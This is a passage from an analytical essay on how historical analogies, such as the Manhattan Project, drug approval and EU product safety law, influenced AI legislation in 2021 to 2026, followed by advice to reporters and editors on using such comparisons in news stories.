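Jacobson and colleagues think witnesses mattered too. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported Colorado's insurance bill, the insurance industry opposed it, and no academic testified. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and it won Republican votes. But the insurance bill restricted private insurers, while the facial recognition bill mostly restricted police and schools. That difference could explain the Republican votes even if the academics had no influence.

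The researchers also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About 65 percent wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. The parties did disagree about how to regulate it, with 67 percent of Democrats choosing formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted responded, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with the votes.

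Party is therefore the first alternative explanation to check when tracing an analogy's influence on a vote. If a Democrat who cites drug approval votes for a licensing bill, party alone would have predicted that vote. The same vote from a Republican who cited drug approval would be better evidence that the analogy mattered. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they can't show whether the same arguments were just as common for bills that failed.

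### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already drawn on the internet analogy in 2024, when he proposed a "learning period" moratorium and cited a 1998 law that temporarily barred states from taxing internet access. Senator Ted Cruz praised the Clinton administration's light regulation of the internet at a hearing in the same month as the House vote. The analogy therefore passes the timing test, and Thierer's version also included a specific policy, the moratorium.

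Two other explanations also pass this test. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state rules, and states were considering hundreds of AI bills that companies didn't want to follow one by one. No published draft or memo shows whether the committee staff were thinking of 1998 or of the companies.

The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin doesn't show how many senators rejected the internet analogy. By then he had tied the moratorium to broadband money and negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who then withdrew her support. She said the compromise would leave children and artists exposed to technology companies, and her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians' voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected. Blackburn's argument also drew on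 the internet, but it relied on regret over social media rather than the growth of the 1990s.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Preemption returned to Congress on June 4, 2026, in a House draft sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law.

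Preemption had lost ground again by December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on the most capable models, including Trahan's revised one, and none of them overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. The dispute continues outside Congress. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported in late November that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the previous December.

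Supporters of light rules kept making their case throughout. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the midterm elections, argued that the threat of a presidential veto made room for a light-touch law. Because the supporters' argument stayed the same, it can't easily explain why preemption passed the House in 2025, gained a Democratic cosponsor in June 2026 and disappeared from the leading bills by December. Bargaining and the Democrats' election victory explain those changes better.

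Reporters seem to have added little to the comparison. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the length of the pause in its headline and a safety group's objection in the line below, with no mention of the 1990s in either. Those details are probably more useful to a legislative aide than another reference to Bill Clinton.

### From the Manhattan Project to the Genesis Mission

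In November 2024, a commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to Congress. Gibbons quotes the program's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The commission also wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-center companies and the military's highest priority rating for their supplies. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's.

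The recommendation came before the order and could have led to it, but the order's contents don't match the recommendation well. The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research. It did not set up a race to superhuman AI or give companies the contracts the commission had in mind.

The Genesis Mission more closely matches an older plan. In July 2024, four months before the commission reported, the Energy Department published a proposal called FASST, which would use the same laboratories, data and computers to build AI for science and security. If the main parts of the Genesis Mission come from FASST, they were proposed before the Manhattan Project comparison that is supposed to explain them.

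The comparison's appearance in the order is also weak evidence of influence. Several of the national laboratories grew out of the wartime project, so a department that runs them would probably mention it anyway. As a guess, the chance of a mention was 90 percent if the comparison influenced the order and 70 percent if it did not. On those figures, a starting probability of influence of 20 percent rises only to 24 percent. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also compared the effort with the Apollo program. Because the two projects were so different, officials were probably using them to convey the effort's size.

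The analogy may still have helped the order get a president's attention or the department ask for money. Budget requests and internal memos could show this, but most are not public. Congress has not created the program that the commission actually recommended.

Reporters spread the comparison and sometimes tested it. Reuters mentioned the Manhattan Project in its headline about the 2024 recommendation, one of 32 that the commission made that year. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the commission's evidence that China was racing to build such AI and found very little.

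### "Like an FDA drug," a day late

Kevin Hassett's medicines analogy came too late to have started the government's 2026 change in AI policy. He made his remark about an "FDA drug" on May 6. A day earlier, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had reported agreements under which the Commerce Department would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had called them a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

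The comparison could have shaped the executive order Trump signed on June 2, although the order ruled out mandatory approval. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the details are secret. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune in August that the White House would show its framework for vetting models only to selected companies that might take part. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. Without the drafts, researchers have only speeches to study, and those are the most likely to contain rhetoric.

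Journalists and commentators linked Hassett's remark to an existing slogan, "FDA for AI", and then judged the order against it. The comparison made it easy to see that the order lacked the power to refuse a release. It also gave opponents such as David Sacks a convenient target.

### Product safety in the European Union

The comparison behind the EU's AI Act is visible in the law itself. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it based the rules for high-risk AI on the system already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that system, a manufacturer checks its product against safety requirements, often by following official technical standards. For some products, an outside body must confirm the result. The manufacturer then attaches the CE mark, which is found on phone chargers, and may sell the product across the EU. The AI Act repeats these steps for high-risk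 AI, including the mark.

This is far stronger evidence than a line in a preamble, because a drafter who wanted only a reassuring comparison would have had no reason to copy the inspection bodies and the paperwork. Yet the comparison may not have been the cause. The EU has clear powers to harmonize rules for its single market, the Commission had used the product system for decades, and its officials knew how to write such laws. They may have chosen the familiar system first and then thought of AI as a product because the system required it.

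Other ways of describing AI were available. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 49 AI policy documents and found that they attributed part of the problem to the dominance of a few large companies. Product safety law does not address that dominance, so a diagnosis can be common in policy documents without determining which legal instrument is chosen.

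As with drug approval, the analogy was hard to apply to general-purpose models, because they have no single stated use. The final law of 2024 has a separate chapter on such models. Member states had a draft article on general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so the excitement over ChatGPT can explain why the rules grew but not how they began.

Modeling the law on a mature system of product standards has also affected the timetable, because the law is hard to apply before its own standards exist. Standards bodies were late with the technical standards for high-risk AI, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. In May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to move most of them from August 2026 to December 2027.

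News stories often called the act the world's first comprehensive AI law, a phrase that the EU's own institutions promoted. Readers could not tell from this phrase that much of the law came from rules for products such as lifts. Reporters could have made the product comparison themselves and explained that companies check most high-risk AI systems themselves, which makes the EU's system much weaker than drug approval.

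### Britain's change of course in 2023

On March 29, 2023, the British government published a plan to regulate AI lightly through existing agencies. By November it had held an international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test the most capable models. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the change to a sense of crisis after the release of powerful generative models and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity.

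The sequence mostly supports this. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development appeared on March 22, too late to affect a plan that officials had almost finished. The government announced a £100 million taskforce on April 24. On May 30, company heads and scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on June 7. The taskforce came before the statement, so this particular nuclear comparison could have influenced only the summit.

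A rival explanation is that ChatGPT alone would have forced governments to act. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines the British summit alongside the G7's Hiroshima process and OECD reports, all early responses to generative AI. Since other governments also acted, the new technology probably explains why Britain responded at all. The threat frame better explains why Britain held a summit about extreme risks instead of, for example, passing a copyright law. A summit also suited Sunak's aim of giving Britain a leading international role after it left the EU.

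On April 13 the Financial Times published an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth, who wanted to slow the race toward what he called "God-like AI". In June the government put him in charge of the taskforce. Few newspaper articles have such a direct connection to a policy. But Hogarth was not a reporter, and ministers may have chosen him for his knowledge and contacts. To show that the essay influenced his appointment, a researcher would want emails from those weeks or an official's account of how his name came up.

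Headlines in The New York Times and on the BBC's website made the May statement starker by mentioning extinction but not nuclear war or pandemics. As a result, many readers saw the comparison only if they opened the story.

Britain changed its institutions more than its laws. The AI Safety Institute survived a change of government and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

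### Autumn 2026: many warnings, no law

Frequent nuclear comparisons had not been enough to produce a law in the United States by the autumn of 2026. That September, Gibbons called the comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and media accounts. The heads of leading AI companies were also asking for rules, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their warnings as colliding with "political intransigence in Washington".

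Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the obstacles to legislation. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on development. The Senate majority leader was working on a bill with a Democrat but didn't know whether it would advance, and several Republican senators said they had barely discussed AI at their weekly lunch. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the elections.

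Party leadership, the president and the calendar are enough to explain the inaction. The nuclear comparison also didn't support a single policy. Johnson's point about China treats AI as a race. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's "hoax" claim, wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. His proposal kept the urgency of the 1942 project but reversed nearly everything else, since the government ran the original and its purpose was to build the weapon.

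Some members did propose strong measures. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A permanent ban resembles a treaty that outlaws a weapon, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the bill came from that analogy. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI has a more concrete nuclear connection, because that department looks after America's nuclear weapons. However, the department's computers and security clearances would be reason enough to choose it.

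On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order under a headline about the era of "Super Intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them. An official order can thus change a term while the policy stays the same.

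A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had given developers of the most capable models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. The bomb analogy suggests a regulator like an intelligence chief rather than outside auditors, but there is too little on the record to infer much from either choice about what officials had in mind.

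Congress had still passed nothing by December 4, though the proposals had become much more specific. Hashim and colleagues compare the three leading bills:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Put government evaluators inside companies, set safety standards, let the commerce secretary block a release, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
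| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Require a license before release, with testing by independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Use independent testing and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None is built around inspectors abroad or a treaty on chips, though the autumn's nuclear comparisons might have led readers to expect one that was. The regulatory tools are closer to drug approval and reactor licensing, which would lead to nearly the same clauses in a bill. Only the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development have no obvious model in either, and they closely follow what AI researchers and company heads had been requesting since the summer.

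Reporters mainly added a contrast between worried executives and an idle Congress. The PBS and Barrett headlines both pair the companies' appeals with the politicians' response. Roll Call's story mentions the Manhattan Project because Tillis brought it up. The bills' texts are public and will change, so editors who want to know whether their own comparisons influence them can save each draft, note when a comparison first appears in a story or a hearing, and see whether any clause changes afterwards.

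## Choosing and writing an analogy in a news story

Reporters rarely find out whether a comparison affected a bill, but they do decide whether to print the comparison and what to put next to it. The six steps below run from the first draft to the headline. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure in a newsroom. Experiments on other subjects support some steps, and the rest are matters of judgment.

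### Decide whether the story needs a comparison

A comparison belongs in a news story if readers would understand less without it, or if an influential person has made it and that is news. A reporter can check the first condition by deleting the comparison and seeing whether the story loses information. A story about a chatbot usually loses nothing without "AI is the new electricity," but a sentence about approval is less informative without "as one must for a new drug."

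Published advice to AI reporters, which is based on experience rather than experiments, mostly recommends restraint. Since 2023 the Associated Press Stylebook has warned against language that gives AI systems human characteristics. In 2022 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan listed 18 common faults in AI journalism after reading more than 50 articles. One fault is uncritically comparing AI with electricity or the Industrial Revolution, which they consider a marketing tactic. They have since compared AI with electricity themselves, but they explained their reasoning.

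The experiments suggest that an explanation loses little persuasive force without a comparison. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people read explanations of vaccines that either used metaphors or were shorter and more literal. Both kinds improved attitudes to vaccines about equally. People who had read the metaphors gave fuller explanations of their own afterwards, though perhaps only because they had read more.

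A comparison meant only to explain something can still change opinions. In *The metaphor police* (Thibodeau, Crow and Flusberg, 2017), people's attitudes toward law enforcement became more positive when police work was explained by describing officers as guardians, and simple word association couldn't account for the change. But according to *The Impact of Conventional and Novel Metaphors* (2017), research on whether metaphors change people's views of social issues is mixed.

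### Ask who supplied it and what they want

Executives are the most frequent sources in AI coverage, so a comparison often comes from someone who is selling something or wants a favor from the government. A reporter can ask the speaker what the government should do that it isn't doing now, and should put the answer in the same sentence as the comparison. If the speaker has no answer, the comparison is probably only for effect, and the reporter can usually drop it.

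Stone suggests journalists use the list of 49 frames to spot metaphors that speakers choose strategically, but doesn't report testing it in a newsroom.

Attribution is good practice, and it may also affect how readers respond. In experiments James Druckman published in 2001, an argument changed people's opinions when it came from a source they trusted, but not when it came from one they didn't, such as the talk-show host Jerry Springer. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Naming the speaker may therefore matter mostly when readers have a reason to be suspicious, which could include a request for public money.

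### Say which part of the past the speaker means

"The Manhattan Project" can stand for secrecy, haste, public money, state ownership, fear of a rival or scientists' regret. These suggest different policies, so the reporter should ask which of them the speaker means and say so in the story. For example, "a crash program at public expense" is clearer than the project's name. Few reporters on deadline have time for Neustadt and May's full test, but they can ask the speaker this question.

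The names of institutions need the same treatment. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas points out that modeling a proposal on a body such as the IAEA, CERN or the IPCC (the United Nations panel that assesses climate research) tacitly compares AI with what that body deals with. Someone who wants "a CERN for AI" probably wants governments to share a laboratory. Someone who wants "an IPCC for AI" probably wants regular reports from scientists, and neither plan requires inspectors like the IAEA's.

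This step rests mostly on judgment, but one experiment suggests describing the policy itself in ordinary words. *Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion* (Thibodeau, 2016) found that people who had read about a crime "virus" were more likely to support social reforms if the text called the reforms "treatments". The wording didn't increase support when the policy didn't fit the metaphor, as when the text called hiring more police a treatment. A reporter who has just quoted a nuclear comparison should therefore write "limits on chip exports" rather than "nonproliferation". This is only moderate evidence, because Steen and colleagues had trouble reproducing results from the same line of crime experiments.

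### Put the main difference beside the likeness

The main difference is the one that could change the policy. For a legislator considering a request for public money, it matters that the government owned the bomb, while companies own most AI models. Knowing only that the bomb was a device and AI is software wouldn't help the legislator decide.

A story that compares AI to something from the past should say how the two differ in the same passage. In a 2010 study, Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people opposing arguments about a policy at different times. Many people sided with the argument they had read most recently, while those who formed an opinion as they read tended to stick with the first. A critical article the following week may therefore not undo the effect of an unqualified comparison. The study separated the arguments by days or weeks, so we can only guess that the same happens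 between early and late paragraphs of one story. Stating the difference is probably most important in stories for a general audience, since analogies may affect less informed readers more strongly.

A writer can state the difference by criticizing the comparison or by extending it. Jeffrey Scott Mio proposed that metaphors are especially persuasive when they extend an opponent's metaphor. Landau, Keefer and Swanson (2017) tested this in *"Undoing" a Rhetorical Metaphor*. They found that when people relied on a metaphor to understand a complicated issue, a rebuttal that drew out the metaphor's less obvious implications persuaded them more than one that ignored or criticized it.

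A critic of "a Manhattan Project for AI" could object that a chatbot isn't a bomb. Or the critic could extend the comparison by pointing out that in 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission, so a real Manhattan Project for AI might end in public ownership. Extending the comparison is more useful for a columnist than for a reporter, because the studies measured persuasion rather than understanding, and an extended comparison can fit the facts as badly as the original. But a reporter could turn it into a good interview question by asking, "If this is a Manhattan Project, should the government own the result?"

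### Add a second comparison that points to another policy

This step has the best evidence. In experiments that Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault reported in 2004, people were asked political questions, such as whether to let a group with extreme views hold a rally. Those who heard only about free speech became more willing to allow the rally, and those who heard only about the risk of violence became less willing. People who heard both arguments mostly answered in line with values they already held.

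In 2007 Chong and Druckman showed that the strength of arguments matters too. They had some people rate arguments about subjects such as a plan to limit a city's growth, then showed other people different combinations of them. Two strong opposing arguments roughly canceled each other out, but a strong argument beat a weak one. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behavior. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames. Flusberg and colleagues call framing effects relatively small in general, but explain that most experiments compare one wording with another. A small difference between two wordings doesn't show that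 either would have little effect compared with no message.

A second analogy probably makes readers harder to sway, but it may not help them understand the issue. Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally with two historical analogies for AI.

The second comparison should give a different answer to at least one of the five policy questions. If the story presents both the Manhattan Project and Sputnik as races against a rival, Sputnik is a poor second comparison. The Baruch Plan of 1946 comes from the same history as the Manhattan Project but works better because it suggests international control. Maas gives an example from debates about data. People who call data "oil" treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, people who call it "sunlight" want everyone to share it, and people who call it "labor" want rights for those who produce it.

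Ideally, the second comparison comes from a named person whose aims are as clear to readers as the first speaker's. If nobody credible is making one, the reporter can state the main difference instead.

### Check the headline

Many reporters don't write their own headlines, and a headline seldom has room for a qualification. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2014 that misleading headlines affected what people remembered or inferred from articles that were otherwise accurate. Many people don't even open the article. In a 2024 study of more than 35 million Facebook posts, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues found that people had shared about three quarters of the links without clicking on them first.

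If the headline has no room for the qualification, it should leave out the comparison too. The reporter can suggest a headline without the comparison. Alerts, social media posts and automatic summaries can lose a qualification just as easily, so someone should check them as well. The evidence is about headlines in general, but it is strong enough to justify a check that takes less than a minute.

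### A "Manhattan Project moment", rewritten

In this invented example, a company called Corvane has released a model called Tern 4. At the launch, its chief executive called the release "a Manhattan Project moment" and asked for federal land and faster permits for a data center. The first draft has 80 words:

> The race for artificial intelligence reached its Manhattan Project moment on Tuesday, when Corvane unveiled Tern 4, a model so powerful that experts say it could change the balance of power forever. Like the scientists of Los Alamos, Corvane's engineers worked around the clock behind locked doors, knowing a rival might get there first. "We cannot afford to come second," said chief executive Dana Whitlow. Washington must now clear the way or watch China split the next atom.

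Readers don't learn what Tern 4 can do. The reporter makes Whitlow's comparison without attributing it to her and omits her request for land and permits. The paragraph combines haste, secrecy and rivalry without explaining which matters for policy, and it mentions no differences between the two projects. The last sentence uses nuclear language to frame policy as a choice between helping Corvane and losing to China. It also cites unnamed "experts," which would be a fault in any story.

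A version that follows the six steps has 107 words, about a third more:

> Corvane on Tuesday released Tern 4, an AI model that, according to the company's own tests, can run a chemistry laboratory's equipment unsupervised. Chief executive Dana Whitlow, who wants federal land and faster permits for a data center, called the release "a Manhattan Project moment". Both projects were expensive and hurried, but the government owned the bomb, while Corvane is selling Tern 4 to the public. Lena Ortiz, a pharmacologist who wants Congress to require approval of such models, compared it to a new drug, which a regulator must approve before it goes on sale. Unlike a drug, Tern 4 will change every month as Corvane updates it.

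Its headline could be "Corvane seeks federal land after releasing new AI model". The reporter could also leave out both comparisons, which takes only 62 words:

> On Tuesday, Corvane released Tern 4, an AI model that can run a chemistry laboratory's equipment unsupervised, according to the company's tests. No outside body had to approve the release. Chief executive Dana Whitlow is asking for federal land and faster permits for a data center. Lena Ortiz, a pharmacologist, wants Congress to require approval of such models before release.

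| Version | Policies it brings to mind | Policies it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Fewer obstacles for Corvane; a race against China | Approval before release, liability, public ownership |
| Two comparisons | Land and permits, public ownership, approval before release, checks on updates | Liability, agreements between countries |
| No comparison | Land and permits, approval before release | Anything that neither speaker asked for |

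These entries are judgments, and Flusberg and colleagues recommend testing messages because wording that works on one subject or audience may fail on another. An editor could show each version to a few colleagues who don't cover technology and ask what they think the government should do. Their answers would be too few to measure an effect, but could reveal a policy the writer didn't mean to suggest.

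The version without comparisons is the best of the three for this story. That would change if Whitlow's phrase itself became news, for example if the energy secretary repeated it when granting the land.

### Confusion, space, false balance and plain description

Readers may not follow any of the comparisons in an article that likens AI to the atomic bomb, a new drug and the railways. A limit of two analogies per article is only a sensible guess, because nobody seems to have measured how well people understand AI policy after reading one, two or three. Even one analogy can mislead. The FrameWorks Institute warns that people who hear that AI "echoes" bias may blame individual programmers unless the writer explains that the bias comes from society.

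Qualifications also take space, as the 107-word version shows. In a short item it is better to cut the comparison than the qualification.

False balance is a more serious danger. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled American newspaper articles on global warming from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes, although scientists largely agreed that people were contributing. Giving two analogies equal attention can also create false balance if one fits the facts much worse than the other. Kapoor and Narayanan's list includes the related fault of presenting an AI tool's limitations as the opinion of "skeptics". A reporter who can confirm that Corvane sells its model to the public should state it as a fact, without looking for a critic to say it.

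Plain description isn't neutral either. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) points out that even the term "artificial intelligence" is metaphorical. FrameWorks recommends that communicators first define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. In preliminary tests, this definition led people to reject some misconceptions, such as the idea that AI is always accurate. But FrameWorks is advising advocates who work on AI's social effects, and it sees an advantage in making fears of an AI takeover less prominent. In a story about a bill to prevent one, the same definition would favor the bill's opponents. The definition also leaves out that some AI systems can take actions for their users. Plain description is still the better default, because readers can check it more easily than a resemblance to 1945.

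### A short check for editors and legislative aides

An editor with a finished story can ask:

- Does the passage still explain what happened if the comparison is gone?
- Do readers learn who made the comparison and what that person wants?
- What would a reader expect the government to do after this passage, and do the facts support that?
- Does the headline, photograph or alert repeat the comparison without the difference?
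- Has the newsroom used the same comparison for months? Flusberg and colleagues warn that people may come to resist a popular framing.

A legislative aide who reads the story has different work to do:

- Find the original speech or filing, in case the reporter shortened the comparison.
- Answer the five policy questions from the article alone. Any blanks are questions for the speaker.
- Compare the analogy with the bill or budget request that the speaker supports. As with Hassett's "FDA drug" remark, the two may not match.
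- List the policy options in the briefing memo before mentioning any analogy, so that an option doesn't disappear because it doesn't fit the comparison.
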